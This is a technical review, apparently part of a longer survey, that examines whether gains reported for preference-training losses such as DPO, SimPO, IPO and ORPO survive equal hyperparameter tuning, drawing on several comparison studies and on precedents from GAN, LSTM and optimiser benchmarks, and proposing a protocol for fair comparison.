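In *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information*, Viano, Zhou and colleagues (2026) propose RDPO, which uses ratings of how much better the preferred response is. An additional setting, β₁, controls how heavily the method relies on those ratings. They tried five values on Zephyr 7B and used the best one for Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. Because they did not tune β₁ separately on those two models, RDPO's results there are more convincing. However, Zephyr is a fine-tuned Mistral 7B, so only the Llama results show whether the value suits a different model family.

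RDPO had the highest average win rate, but the error bars show the spread across the three models, not across repeated runs of each, so they give little indication of how much a new seed would change the result. How much the five values of β₁ helped also depends on the range of beta values searched for DPO. RDPO learns from ratings that DPO doesn't use, so even with equal tuning, a win would not show that RDPO's loss makes better use of the same data.

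A comparison is fairer in one respect when the new method adds no settings to tune. *Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proposes POET, which cuts the longer response in each pair to the length of the shorter one before training. On Mistral 7B, this raised DPO's length-controlled win rate from 12.9% to 24.7%. POET has no setting of its own, so the gain cannot come from trying several values of one. But cutting a response removes part of its log-ratio from the margin, so the best beta may change. A comparison at a single shared beta could then favour DPO either with or without POET.

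DPO scored 12.9% in that experiment, below the 15.1% that Meng and colleagues report and the 16.3% that Liu and colleagues reached with a tuned beta. Yang and colleagues, who proposed rotating the weights, report only 9.7%. The training recipes were not identical, and the starting models' scores differed by up to three points, so tuning explains only part of this range. Still, published DPO scores for Mistral 7B differ by more than SimPO's lead over DPO. POET's 24.7% is well above all of them, so its gain is harder to attribute to a weak baseline.

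### Precedents in other fields

The same problem has arisen in other areas of machine learning. In *Are GANs Created Equal?*, Lucic, Kurach and colleagues (2017) compared seven generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network learns to generate images that a second network misclassifies as real. They tried 100 random configurations of each GAN on each dataset and retrained the best ones 50 times. They scored the results by Fréchet inception distance (FID), which is lower when generated images resemble real ones more closely.

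"Are GANs Created Equal?" concluded that most of the models could reach similar scores with enough tuning, and that a "bad" model with a large budget could beat a "good" one with a small budget. But its results table shows that differences remained after tuning. On a dataset of celebrity faces, the GANs' mean FIDs (lower is better) ranged from 30.0 to 65.6, far more than the variation between seeds. No method was consistently better than the others, though. WGAN GP, the best GAN on faces, was the worst on handwritten digits, with 20.3 against 6.7 for the best.

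Melis and colleagues found that tuning put the LSTM, a design from 1997, back ahead of newer designs that had overtaken it in published results on the Penn Treebank, a standard test of language modelling. They used an automatic tuner to compare the LSTM with recurrent highway networks (RHN) and a design found by neural architecture search (NAS). The tuner needed about 1,500 trials for one of the models.

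| Model | Best earlier perplexity at a similar size | After tuning by Melis and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 69.0 | 58.3 |
| NAS | 64.0 | 59.7 |
| RHN | 65.4 | 62.2 |

The LSTM, the oldest design, went from last to first because it improved by almost 11 points, while the others improved by three or four. Melis and colleagues think RHN's developers had already tuned it more, though they cannot rule out that their own set-up favoured LSTMs. They also changed details of the architecture and the regularisation, so tuning in the narrow sense explains only part of the improvement. Given the noise they measured, they regard a gap of 1.0 as reliable, and the LSTM led NAS by 1.4.

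The most recent case comes from pretraining language models, where developers of several new optimisers had claimed to train a model twice as fast as AdamW. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) changed only the learning rate in an AdamW recipe that many of these developers had used as their baseline. For a model with 100 million parameters, this made training up to twice as fast, a speedup as large as the claimed gains.

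They then tuned AdamW and ten alternatives one setting at a time, repeating the process until no change helped. No alternative was more than 1.4 times as fast as the tuned AdamW, and for models with 1.2 billion parameters the advantage fell to 1.1 times. Even similar optimisers needed different settings. The best weight decay was about 0.6 for Lion and 0.1 for AdamW. Comparing optimisers before the end of a run could also mislead, because the rankings sometimes changed as the learning rate decayed.

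Part of the advantage survived, however. Optimisers that multiply gradients by matrices, such as Muon and Soap, stayed ahead of AdamW at every size tested. Another carefully tuned benchmark from the same year, by Semenov and co-authors, found that two other optimisers beat Muon. Wen and colleagues attribute the disagreement mostly to batch size and partly to the choice of learning rates, so a ranking found at one batch size may not hold at another.

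None of these studies tested preference training, so they cannot show how much of any gain over DPO comes from tuning. They do show that differences in tuning can change results by as much as the gains claimed for new methods, and that some gains remain against a stronger baseline.

### Is ease of tuning a merit?

One could reply that a method that works well after a short search is better for most users, whatever an exhaustive search might find. Lucic and colleagues accept this argument. They gave every GAN the same number of tries, which favours models with few settings to tune, and consider that fair because practitioners face the same difficulty. The argument is stronger for alignment, where each configuration can take hours on several expensive processors.

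A method that is ahead after trying three configurations but behind after 30 is easier to tune, but not better at its best. Showing that it is easier to tune requires the whole curve of expected quality against tuning budget. Comparing a thoroughly tuned new method with DPO at its default settings doesn't show that the new method is easier to tune or that it is better at its best.

The search ranges matter as much as the number of tries. Any method looks easy to tune if its range is narrow and already centred on good values. Card and colleagues warn that giving two methods the same number of tries may not be fair, because they have different settings to search. An established method may also have an advantage that the number of tries does not show. Years of public experiments have narrowed the range for DPO, for example, while a loss published last month has been tested only by its developers.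 Lechner, Hasani and colleagues (2022), in *PyHopper*, call unequal tuning budgets a hidden bias, but also ask how much tuning a new method should get when a good range is already known for the method it is compared with.

For the same reason, a method's tuning budget should include the tuning used to find its default settings. RMiPO needs no hyperparameter search for its loss, but its constants draw on earlier tuning of SimPO. Whether such constants save work depends on how well they suit new models and data.

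Lucic and colleagues ran a test of this kind. They used a dataset of clothing images to choose a narrow range for each setting, then drew 50 configurations from those ranges for each of the other datasets. The ranges transferred well for one of the older GANs and less well for WGAN. An equivalent test for preference losses would choose the ranges using one model and dataset, then measure how quickly each method reaches a good score on models from other families and on data its developers had not used.

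## What happens to the rankings when methods are tuned more equally?

When researchers tune alignment losses more evenly, most of the gaps between them shrink to a point or two and their ranking changes from one model to the next. A more consistent difference is that, on larger models, losses that compare the two responses in a pair have beaten losses that score each one separately.

The main evidence comes from Gorbatovski and colleagues, who tuned eight losses on five models. An earlier comparison by Saeidi and colleagues covered fewer losses at one model size and kept beta fixed.

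### Eight losses on five models

For the chat experiments, Gorbatovski and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B on 208,000 UltraChat dialogues, then trained each for one epoch on 61,000 UltraFeedback pairs. For the mathematics experiments, they used Qwen2.5 7B and 14B and about 53,000 pairs of worked solutions. One configuration took three to six hours on eight A100 GPUs, and the whole project used 651 GPU-days.

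DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO are pairwise losses, which depend only on the difference between the two responses' scores. ASFT, NCA, APO-Zero and Cal-DPO are pointwise losses, which raise the preferred response's score and lower the rejected one's separately. Cal-DPO fits the pointwise group slightly less well because its formula also contains a DPO term. But at its best beta on the 8B model, 0.0003, the pointwise terms have target log-ratios of plus and minus 1,667 nats, and their gradient is much larger than that of the DPO term.

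The table shows the best result for each loss. AlpacaEval 2 scores are length-controlled, and the mathematics column is an average over six sets of problems whose answers can be checked without a judge.

| Loss | Type | Llama 3B, AlpacaEval 2 | Llama 8B, AlpacaEval 2 | Llama 8B, Arena-Hard | Qwen 7B, maths | Qwen 14B, maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | – | 5.02% | 10.27% | 2.6% | 22.16% | 23.99% |
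| DPO | pairwise | 11.43% | 26.82% | 19.0% | 30.17% | 32.78% |
| IPO | pairwise | 11.24% | 28.18% | 19.1% | 29.96% | 32.27% |
| SimPO | pairwise | 10.56% | 27.65% | 21.5% | 28.92% | 31.48% |
| ORPO | pairwise | 10.67% | 28.25% | 20.9% | 29.66% | 32.77% |
| APO-Zero | pointwise | 10.36% | 23.15% | 17.3% | 28.37% | 30.81% |
| NCA | pointwise | 10.33% | 23.21% | 15.1% | 28.61% | 30.79% |
| Cal-DPO | pointwise | 10.62% | 23.19% | 15.2% | 29.36% | 30.97% |
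| ASFT | pointwise | 10.63% | 20.82% | 13.5% | 29.03% | 30.78% |

On the 3B chat model, all eight losses roughly double the starting score and finish within 1.1 points of one another, with standard errors of about half a point. The differences are even less clear on the Reddit summaries, where seven losses win between 90.2% and 92.6% of comparisons, with a standard error of about 1.3 points for 500 posts. APO-Zero, a pointwise loss, scores highest there, and only ASFT, at 87.2%, is noticeably behind.

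At 8B, the pairwise losses lead on both benchmarks. Gorbatovski and colleagues report the same separation on Mistral 7B, where every pairwise loss beat every pointwise one on Arena-Hard and on AlpacaEval 2, with and without length correction. On Mistral, IPO had the best length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 score (24.5%) and SimPO had the best Arena-Hard score (22.3%). In mathematics, every pairwise loss beat every pointwise one at 14B but not at 7B, where SimPO fell below Cal-DPO and ASFT.

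### Is DPO still the best?

Gorbatovski and colleagues write in their introduction that after tuning "all methods perform similarly or worse than DPO". This is hard to reconcile with their own results at 8B, where DPO scores lowest of the four pairwise losses on both benchmarks and they call ORPO the best overall. It fits the mathematics results better, since DPO has the highest average at both sizes, although it leads ORPO by 0.01 points at 14B.

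"Similarly" is easier to defend than "worse". ORPO's lead over DPO on AlpacaEval 2 is 1.4 points, and each score has a standard error of about 0.8. The lead also depends on a single run. Averaged over each loss's three best configurations, the order is quite different:

| Loss (Llama 3.1 8B, AlpacaEval 2) | Best configuration | Mean of the best three |
|---|---|---|
| ORPO | 28.25% | 25.67% |
| IPO | 28.18% | 27.07% |
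| SimPO | 27.65% | 26.99% |
| DPO | 26.82% | 26.16% |
| Best pointwise loss | 23.21% (NCA) | 22.75% (Cal-DPO) |

ORPO drops from first to last among the pairwise losses because its second and third configurations averaged only 24.4%. With slightly worse luck or one fewer grid point, it would have finished behind DPO. All four pairwise losses still score well above the pointwise losses by either measure.

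### How strong is the case against pointwise losses?

To test the split between pairwise and pointwise losses, Gorbatovski and colleagues subtracted the mean score of the pointwise losses from that of the pairwise losses, then did the same for all 70 ways of dividing the eight losses into two groups of four. If the true division gives the largest difference, p is 1/70, or 0.014, the smallest value possible in this test. At 8B, p was 0.014 on all four measures tested, including MT-Bench with Kimi K2.5 as the judge. At 3B, it was 0.014 on two of the four measures, 0.057 on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 and 0.44 on MT-Bench.

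The p-value of 0.014 counts as evidence only if the experimenters had this division in mind before they saw the scores. Barring ties, one of the 70 divisions always puts the four highest scorers together, so some division always reaches 0.014. The repetitions are stronger evidence than the test because, even if the Llama results suggested the split, finding exactly the same top four on Mistral, and again on Qwen 14B, would be an unlikely coincidence. But the eight losses are the same each time, so the repetition mostly supports a claim about these losses, and less directly a claim about pairwise losses in general.

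The tuning was less even than "six betas and four learning rates" suggests. This can't easily explain the result, though, because on the 8B model the imbalance favoured the side that lost.

| Loss | Betas in the main grid | Learning rates | Configurations |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 6 | 3 | 18 |
| IPO | 6 | 3 | 18 |
| SimPO | 7 | 1 | 7 |
| ORPO | 6 | 4 | 24 |
| ASFT | 6 | 4 | 24 |
| APO-Zero | 7 | 4 | 28 |
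| Cal-DPO | 6 | 4 | 24 |
| NCA | 9 | 4 | 36 |

The pointwise losses had 112 configurations in total and the pairwise losses had 67. SimPO had only seven, because Gorbatovski and colleagues took its learning rate and the ratio of γ to beta from earlier work, but it still beat all the pointwise losses. SimPO had far more configurations in other experiments. If every combination was tried, the Mistral sweep contained up to 224 configurations of SimPO and 24 of DPO, so SimPO's Arena-Hard win there should count for somewhat less. On mathematics at 7B, SimPO had up to 264 configurations but still came last among the pairwise losses.

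The range of learning rates is more of a worry, because several methods did best at its limits. On the 8B model, APO-Zero, NCA and Cal-DPO all did best at 0.0000003, the lowest rate in the search, so they might have improved at a lower one. DPO and IPO did best at the highest rate, 0.000001, so they might also have improved with a wider search. The Mistral results are somewhat reassuring, because all four pairwise losses came out ahead even though they did best at the lowest rate.

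The most direct test keeps the score the same and changes only how it enters the loss. ORPO and ASFT form such a pair, since both use log-odds. Gorbatovski and colleagues built two more pairs for mathematics. One uses the reshaped probability from AlphaPO, and the other is based on the reference model's probability divided by the trained model's, which corresponds to a forward KL divergence.

| Score | 7B, pairwise | 7B, pointwise | 14B, pairwise | 14B, pointwise |
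|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds (ORPO and ASFT) | 29.66% | 29.03% | 32.77% | 30.78% |
| AlphaPO | 29.45% | 29.22% | 31.58% | 29.23% |
| Forward KL | 26.73% | 26.43% | 28.39% | 27.50% |

The pairwise version wins all six comparisons. At 7B the AlphaPO and forward-KL gaps are within the variation between seeds, while at 14B the gaps are 0.9 to 2.4 points and most are well outside it. However, the seeds seem to be for sampling answers, so this variation doesn't show how much a new training run would change the scores.

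The two new pairs are also a slightly harsh test of the pointwise form. With the settings that worked best, both scores are always below zero, where the pointwise loss pushes a preferred response upwards with at least half its maximum strength. The pairwise loss has no such fixed zero point. ORPO and ASFT are the fairer comparison, and they differ by two points at 14B.

### Why might comparing responses work better?

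Gorbatovski and colleagues trace the difference to what they call prompt bias, the average score of the responses to a given prompt. Some prompts have answers that all score high, perhaps because they are formulaic, and others have answers that all score low. A pointwise loss trains the model to change that average, but a pairwise loss does not, because adding the same amount to both scores leaves the pairwise loss unchanged.

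ASFT can push hard on a pair of responses that the model already ranks correctly. If beta is 1 and the preferred response scores 3 and the rejected one 1, ORPO pushes the scores apart with a strength of 0.12 on each. ASFT pushes the preferred score up with a strength of only 0.05 and the rejected score down with 0.73, because it pushes hard on any rejected response with a positive score. If the scores were 1 and −1, the gap would still be 2 and ORPO's push would be the same, but ASFT would push each score with a strength of 0.27.

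On this account, a pointwise loss uses some of the network's capacity to raise or lower the scores of all responses to a prompt together. On an easy task, the network has enough capacity left for pointwise losses to match pairwise ones. On a very hard task, it has too little capacity to remove this prompt-level bias, and both kinds of loss do about equally badly. Pairwise losses should therefore have an advantage on tasks of intermediate difficulty. Gorbatovski and colleagues place the summarisation task at the easy end, the 3B chat model at the hard end, and the 8B and Mistral chat models in the middle.

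They tested the idea with tiny networks of one to eight hidden units, which had to rank two candidate answers to each of 2,000 prompts. In one version of the data, they added 0.9 to both answers' scores for half the prompts. Without this addition, all the losses were equally accurate at every network size. With it, the losses had similar accuracy at one hidden unit, the pairwise losses were more accurate at three, and the gap closed again in networks with more than four. The pointwise losses also reduced the differences in average score between prompts more than the pairwise losses did.

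In the real models, the 8B models' scores showed the same contrast in how much they varied between prompts, while the 3B results were mixed. These results support the account's claim that pointwise training removes prompt bias, but not its claim that removing this bias is what lowers the model's quality.

Nobody measured how hard each task was before looking at the gap, either. A missing gap can mean that the task was too easy or too hard, so the account can fit nearly any result. It does make one testable prediction, that the pairwise lead on UltraFeedback should shrink again for a sufficiently large model. The toy experiment also held beta at 1 for every loss, which is odd because the paper's own results show ASFT gaining 43 points on summaries once beta can vary.

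### Changes to the rest of the training recipe

Like beta and the learning rate, the choice between one and two training stages can reorder the losses. In an experiment with Llama 3.1 8B that used only UltraFeedback, ORPO in its original one-stage form scored 14.8% on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2, compared with 23.4% for DPO. When Gorbatovski and colleagues fine-tuned the model first and then applied ORPO's preference term alone, ORPO scored 24.1%. DPO remained ahead by about two points on the AlpacaEval 2 win rate without length control and on Arena-Hard.

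ASFT gained much less from the same change, rising from 14.5% to 16.4%. It would also need a tuned beta, and even with one it stayed last on the 8B chat model.

The rankings also changed with the amount of fine-tuning data. Gorbatovski and colleagues repeated the preference training from models fine-tuned on between 1% and 100% of UltraChat. With about 10% of the data, every loss reached at least 95% of its full-data score. With 1% to 5%, DPO and IPO did best, and at 3% ASFT overtook ORPO and SimPO. These runs reused the settings that had worked best with all the data, so some of the reordering may have occurred because those settings no longer suited the starting model.

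### The best run and the typical run

Ahrabian and colleagues used about 86,000 GPU-hours, compared with roughly 15,600 for Gorbatovski and colleagues, on only three losses and one model. They were more interested in which loss gives a good result after only a short search than in which has the highest peak.

They trained Phi-3 Medium on SafeRLHF, a dataset about safety and helpfulness, and tested it on prompts from a different source, Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data. A small reward model from the OpenAssistant project scored the responses. The table gives the best run for each of DPO, length-normalised DPO (LN-DPO) and SimPO, with percentages calculated from the reported changes relative to DPO.

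| | DPO | LN-DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins against the dataset's preferred response | 77.1% | 77.7% | 79.5% |
| Wins against the fine-tuned model | 60.7% | 62.0% | 63.7% |
| Mean length (tokens) | 120 | 101 | 92 |
| KL divergence as measured in the paper | 55 | 41 | 44 |

The average reward scores for the three losses differ by less than 0.05, on a scale where DPO scores 1.6. In direct comparison, the best SimPO model beat the best DPO model on 51.1% of prompts and lost on 47.5%. SimPO's answers are also the shortest, so a preference for longer answers doesn't explain its lead.

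SimPO's small lead came with a search over 24 combinations of settings (four values of beta and six of gamma), while DPO's search covered only five values of beta. The learning rates and numbers of epochs were the same for both. As in the earlier example of 24 tries against 5, the method with more tries would come out ahead 83% of the time if the two losses were equally good. Ahrabian and colleagues found that results varied a lot between configurations, so a lead of two or three points is about what one would expect even without a real difference.

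They then compared the models at each loss's 75th percentile, meaning the configuration that beats three quarters of the others. Here DPO's win rate against SimPO fell from 47.5% to 44.3%. This comparison doesn't favour methods with more configurations, because a larger grid doesn't by itself raise the 75th percentile. But it depends heavily on which values the grid covers, and four of the five DPO betas regularised more strongly than any LN-DPO setting, at least for responses of typical length.

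Gorbatovski and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion about robustness. In their runs, training was generally more stable and less likely to reduce quality with losses that use a reference model, such as DPO, than with losses that don't, such as SimPO. They found that using a reference model had no effect on the best attainable score.

The learning rates might explain part of the conflict. Ahrabian and colleagues searched from 0.000001 to 0.00002, and Gorbatovski and colleagues from 0.0000003 to 0.000001, so the lowest rate in the first search was the highest in the second. Lambert notes that DPO needs unusually low learning rates, so a search that starts at 0.000001 and includes three-epoch runs has many settings that could overtrain the model. But the models, data and batch sizes also differed, and nobody has run both grids on the same model.

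### How much depends on the preference data?

In a third comparison, *Towards Improved Preference Optimization Pipeline*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (November 2024) trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Mistral 7B Instruct with each loss at eight learning rates, from 0.000001 to 0.000008. Two of the losses were designed to keep the preferred response's probability from falling. Their version of contrastive preference optimisation (CPO) adds a supervised term to SimPO, and DPO-Positive (DPOP) penalises any fall in that probability below its level under the reference model.

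The experiments also compared two ways of labelling the data. For each UltraFeedback prompt, the model being trained wrote five responses. Either a reward model called ArmoRM scored all five, or a Llama model compared them two at a time, with the winner of each comparison then compared against the next response. The table gives AlpacaEval 2 win rates with Mixtral 8x7B as judge, so they are not comparable with win rates judged by GPT-4 Turbo.

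| Model and labeller | DPO | IPO | SimPO | CPO | DPOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, ArmoRM | 58.1% | 57.0% | 65.2% | 55.7% | 48.9% |
| Llama 8B, Llama 8B as judge | 72.9% | 69.9% | 66.8% | 82.9% | 54.7% |
| Llama 8B, Llama 70B as judge | 73.1% | 71.3% | 85.3% | 79.7% | 54.2% |
| Mistral 7B, Llama 8B as judge | 60.3% | 58.3% | 57.4% | 47.4% | 42.0% |
| Mistral 7B, Llama 70B as judge | 67.8% | 65.5% | 61.1% | 48.6% | 41.3% |
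| Configurations searched, at most | 16 | 24 | 48 | 144 | 48 |

The winner changes with the labels even when the model and the prompts stay the same. On Llama, SimPO leads with ArmoRM's labels, CPO with those of the smaller judge and SimPO again with those of the larger one. On Mistral, DPO leads with both judges, and CPO, which had the most configurations, is far behind. (Chen and colleagues also list Mistral scores for ArmoRM's labels, but they took the ones for DPO, IPO and SimPO from public models, so those say little about equal tuning.)

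DPO's wins on Mistral are the easiest results to trust, because DPO had the smallest search. SimPO's 12-point lead on Llama with the larger judge is harder to interpret, but the number of configurations tried can't explain it. Going from 16 to 48 configurations raises the expected best score by about half a standard deviation, so the standard deviation across configurations would have to be about 26 points to produce a lead that large.

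Replacing the smaller judge with the larger one raised SimPO by 18.5 points but DPO by only a quarter of a point, which looks strange. SimPO may benefit more from good labels, or one of the SimPO searches may have missed the good settings. Chen and colleagues searched only two values of γ. Repeated training runs with both sets of labels would show how much of the jump is due to chance.

Better labels helped DPO more consistently than a different loss did. Switching from ArmoRM to the larger Llama judge raised DPO's score on Llama by 15 points. Part of that gain may reflect the evaluation method, since both the new labels and the scores came from a language model comparing answers. Mixtral's choices matched the larger Llama judge's in 82% of pairs and ArmoRM's in 75%.

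Chen and colleagues add a penalty to DPO, IPO or SimPO that applies only once the preferred response's log-probability has dropped by more than a set allowance. They tried five allowances, so each modified loss had five times as many configurations as the original. On Llama with the best labels, the penalty raised DPO from 73.1% to 74.4% and SimPO from 85.3% to 85.9%. On Mistral, it raised SimPO's AlpacaEval score by four points but lowered its Arena-Hard score by almost eight. Although the penalty is their own proposal, they say plainly that it does not improve the results significantly. They recommend it because it reaches the same quality with a smaller drop in the preferred response's probability.

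### DPO against PPO

None of these three comparisons includes PPO or any other method that generates new responses during training. The original 2023 comparison of DPO with PPO did not establish how much further tuning would have helped PPO. Later results have been less favourable to DPO. Gorbatovski and colleagues cite comparisons by Xu, Tang and their respective co-authors as showing the limits of direct alignment methods relative to RLHF, and Chen and colleagues write that online methods have generally outperformed offline ones.

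Equal tuning is harder to arrange between PPO and DPO than between two direct preference losses. PPO needs a reward model, which has its own settings and training run, and each PPO run takes longer because the model has to generate responses during training. Trying ten configurations of each method would therefore take much more computing for PPO.

The two methods also learn from different data. PPO trains on its own current responses, while offline DPO trains on a fixed set of pairs. If changing the labeller can change DPO's score by 15 points, a comparison that gives PPO a strong new reward model and DPO an old set of labels may mostly measure the difference in labels. One remedy is to train DPO on fresh responses from the starting model, labelled by the reward model that PPO uses. If PPO still scored higher, that would be better evidence for training online.

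For now, the finding about pairwise losses applies only to offline training. Gorbatovski and colleagues say it does not automatically carry over to online or repeated preference training, where new responses keep changing the average score for each prompt.

### Which differences survive?

SimPO's lead over DPO does not hold in general. Meng and colleagues reported a 6.4-point lead on Mistral 7B. The next table lists the later comparisons, one for each model and set of labels with scores for both methods.

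| Source | Model and data | Measure | SimPO minus DPO (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gorbatovski and colleagues | Llama 3B, chat | AlpacaEval 2 | −0.9 |
| Gorbatovski and colleagues | Llama 8B, chat | AlpacaEval 2 | +0.8 |
| Gorbatovski and colleagues | Llama 3B, summaries | Win rate | +0.4 |
| Gorbatovski and colleagues | Qwen 7B, maths | Average score | −1.3 |
| Gorbatovski and colleagues | Qwen 14B, maths | Average score | −1.3 |
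| Ahrabian and colleagues | Phi-3 Medium, safety and helpfulness | Wins against the fine-tuned model | +3.0 |
| Chen and colleagues | Llama 8B, ArmoRM labels | AlpacaEval 2 | +7.1 |
| Chen and colleagues | Llama 8B, smaller judge | AlpacaEval 2 | −6.1 |
| Chen and colleagues | Llama 8B, larger judge | AlpacaEval 2 | +12.2 |
| Chen and colleagues | Mistral 7B, smaller judge | AlpacaEval 2 | −3.0 |
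| Chen and colleagues | Mistral 7B, larger judge | AlpacaEval 2 | −6.7 |

SimPO leads in five comparisons and DPO in six. The gaps are small where the search over beta was wide and large where it was coarse, with only two values tried for DPO and three for SimPO. This suggests, but doesn't establish, that many of the large gaps arose because the search missed better settings. All the coarse searches come from one study with its own data and judge, which could also explain the gaps.

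IPO's reputation as a weak loss for chat models also seems to result from how it was tuned. Yang and colleagues, in their work on rotating the weights, found that IPO scored about half as much as DPO on Mistral 7B. In the tables above, where each loss was tuned separately, the two never differ by more than three points. When Gorbatovski and colleagues tuned eight losses on Mistral, IPO had the best length-controlled score. IPO was invented to provide a finite target margin, but this has not given it a consistent advantage.

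The disadvantage of pointwise losses is the difference most likely to be real, at least for models of 7 billion parameters or more trained offline on fixed pairs. It appeared on three of the four models of that size, in most cases by more than the noise, and it appeared on Llama 8B even though the pointwise losses had more configurations. But all of this evidence comes from one group, and the reason for the difference is still uncertain. DPOP did poorly almost as consistently, coming last in all five of Chen and colleagues' AlpacaEval comparisons. A loss that prevents any fall in the preferred response's probability seems to restrict the model too much, which fits the earlier finding that summaries improved while that probability fell a little.

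## What must a fair comparison of alignment methods hold equal?

What a comparison must hold equal depends on the question it is meant to answer. The best method may differ depending on whether the question is which gives the best model when all are fully tuned, which gives the best model after a limited hyperparameter search, or which improves quality most for a given KL divergence from the reference model.

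AlgoPerf, a public benchmark for optimisers such as AdamW, shows how much the answer can change. It measures how quickly an optimiser trains networks to a target score on tasks such as translation and speech recognition. Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms*, tried 100 configurations of each of four optimisers on nine tasks. Each speed below is the time allowed divided by the time needed, averaged over the tasks.

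| Optimiser | Speed with the best configuration for each task | Speed with the best single configuration for all tasks | Configurations with a speed of 0.2 or less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muon | 1.97 | 0.93 | 71% |
| NAdamW | 1.51 | 0.99 | 70% |
| AdEMAMix | 1.40 | 0.58 | 85% |
| DiLoCo | 1.28 | 0.79 | 1% |

Muon is the fastest when tuned separately for each task, while NAdamW, a close relative of AdamW, is slightly ahead when one configuration must be used for all nine tasks. DiLoCo has the highest expected speed when at most five configurations can be tried, because its configurations almost never fail. Some of the times are extrapolated from unfinished runs, so the small gap between NAdamW and Muon in the middle column means little.

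To compare fully tuned alignment methods, researchers have to tune each method until more runs stop helping, even if one method needs more runs than the other. If the search is limited, they should give each method the same budget and report the expected quality at that budget and every smaller one. To compare quality at equal KL divergence, they need models from each method that cover a similar range of KL.

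### A protocol

Most of the rules apply to all three questions.

1. Before the first run, fix the question, the search ranges and the measure that will decide the result.
2. Start every method from the same fine-tuned model, train on the same preference pairs, and test with the same prompts, sampling settings and judge.
3. Give every method the same tuning budget, in runs or in computing time. (For a comparison of fully tuned methods, this is a minimum.)
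4. Use pilot runs to find a range of beta for each method that produces a similar range of KL divergence.
5. Search beta and the learning rate together, along with any settings the method adds.
6. If the best value lies at the edge of its range, widen the range. Count the extra runs and allow the other method as many.
7. Choose the best configuration by its responses to validation prompts. The loss can't be used to choose between betas, and the test prompts must stay unseen.
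8. Train the chosen configuration again with several new seeds, and report the mean and spread on the test prompts.
9. Publish the settings and scores of every run, including the failures.

Lechner and colleagues list three ways to equalise tuning: the same running time, the same number of tries, or the same list of candidate settings. A shared list works for the learning rate if the ranges suit both methods, but it doesn't work for beta, because beta has a different scale in DPO and SimPO.

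Comparing methods over equal numbers of runs gives different results from comparing them over equal computing time when one method takes longer per run. If a PPO run takes four times as long as a DPO run, 24 DPO runs take as long as six PPO runs. If both methods' scores average 20 with a standard deviation of 3, the expected best score is then 25.8 for DPO and 23.8 for PPO, although the methods are equally good. That two-point lead matters to a developer with a fixed computing budget, but it isn't evidence that DPO's best achievable score is higher. Researchers who run 24 configurations of each method can report both comparisons by also giving PPO's expected best score from six runs.

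Matching the ranges of beta requires measuring KL, because the two are only loosely related. *Generalized Preference Optimization* (2024), which studied a family of offline losses, found that regularisation strength correlated with KL much better at large betas than at small ones. A practical check is whether each range runs from models that have hardly improved to models whose quality has passed its peak. If quality is still rising at one end, the range is too narrow, whatever the KL values are.

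### Two methods with 24 runs each

Suppose a laboratory compares DPO with SimPO on chat data and can afford 24 runs of each. It could divide them as follows.

| Stage | DPO | SimPO | Runs per method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | beta 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1 | beta 0.3, 3 and 30 | 3 |
| Search | random draws of beta and learning rate | random draws of beta, learning rate and γ/beta | 12 |
| Widening | beyond any edge where the best value lies, otherwise near the best value | the same | 4 |
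| Reruns | best configuration, new seeds | best configuration, new seeds | 5 |

Random draws are better than a grid because SimPO has three settings, and a grid of 12 points could test only two or three values of each, while 12 random draws test 12. The pilot runs count towards the search, so each method has 19 configurations to choose from. SimPO has a larger space to search with the same number of configurations. That disadvantage is fair if the question is which method is better after a limited search. If the question is which method is better when fully tuned, SimPO may need more runs.

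The number of reruns limits how small a gap the laboratory can detect. With five reruns of each method, if scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, a 95% confidence interval for the difference between the two means is about ±2.2 points, not counting uncertainty from the choice of test prompts. When the methods are tuned equally, most gaps between losses are only a point or two, so this design would often fail to show which method is better. Narrowing the interval to ±1 point would take about 18 reruns of each method.

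If each run took as long as those of Gorbatovski and colleagues, all 48 would take 6 to 12 days on one machine with eight GPUs.

With six runs per method, the laboratory could try three configurations and rerun the best one three times. The interval then widens to ±3.4 points. If SimPO wins by five points, the laboratory can claim that SimPO did better on this model and dataset after a search of three configurations from the stated ranges. It cannot claim that SimPO is better when fully tuned, and it should report a two-point gap as unresolved.

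To show that a new method beats DPO, an uneven split of runs is more convincing. The laboratory could fix the new method's settings in advance, train it with three seeds, and use the other nine runs for DPO, with six for different configurations and three for reruns. If the new method still wins by more than 3.4 points, its own tuning can't explain the lead. But fixing settings in advance can weaken the new method. In the AlgoPerf sweeps, the best single configuration kept only 42% to 66% of the speed that came from tuning for each task. Two chat datasets probably differ less than translation and MRI reconstruction do, so the loss may be smaller in preference training.

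### AlgoPerf as a precedent

AlgoPerf has enforced tuning rules of this kind since 2023. In its external-tuning track, developers must submit one search range for all tasks. Under the original rules, set out in *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* (2023), the organisers draw 20 configurations from that range, keep the one that reaches a validation target fastest, and score it by how long it takes to reach a separate test target. They repeat the search five times and report the median, which estimates what a typical user would get.

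Repeating the search also shows how much a result depends on luck in finding good settings, which rerunning only the winning configuration does not. *Accelerating Neural Network Training* (Kasimbeg, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) describes an 18-entry competition that cut each search to five configurations but kept the five repetitions. On one image-classification task, three entries reached the target in at least one search but not reliably enough to count. With only one search, any of them could have been credited with a success by luck.

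The competition also used altered versions of its tasks, for instance with a different activation function. An optimiser that failed on an altered version lost its score on the original task, which discouraged developers from overfitting to the known tasks. An alignment benchmark could do the same with a base model or preference dataset that developers had not seen. Such rules require a lot of computation, however. Scoring the 18 entries took about 49,000 hours on eight-GPU machines.

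In the self-tuning track, an optimiser must use one configuration for every task or tune itself during the timed run. The 2026 report covers 13 entries in this track, of which Schedule-Free AdamW came first, reaching the target on six of nine tasks. A similar rule on tuning would suit SimPER and RMiPO, whose developers say that their losses need no search.

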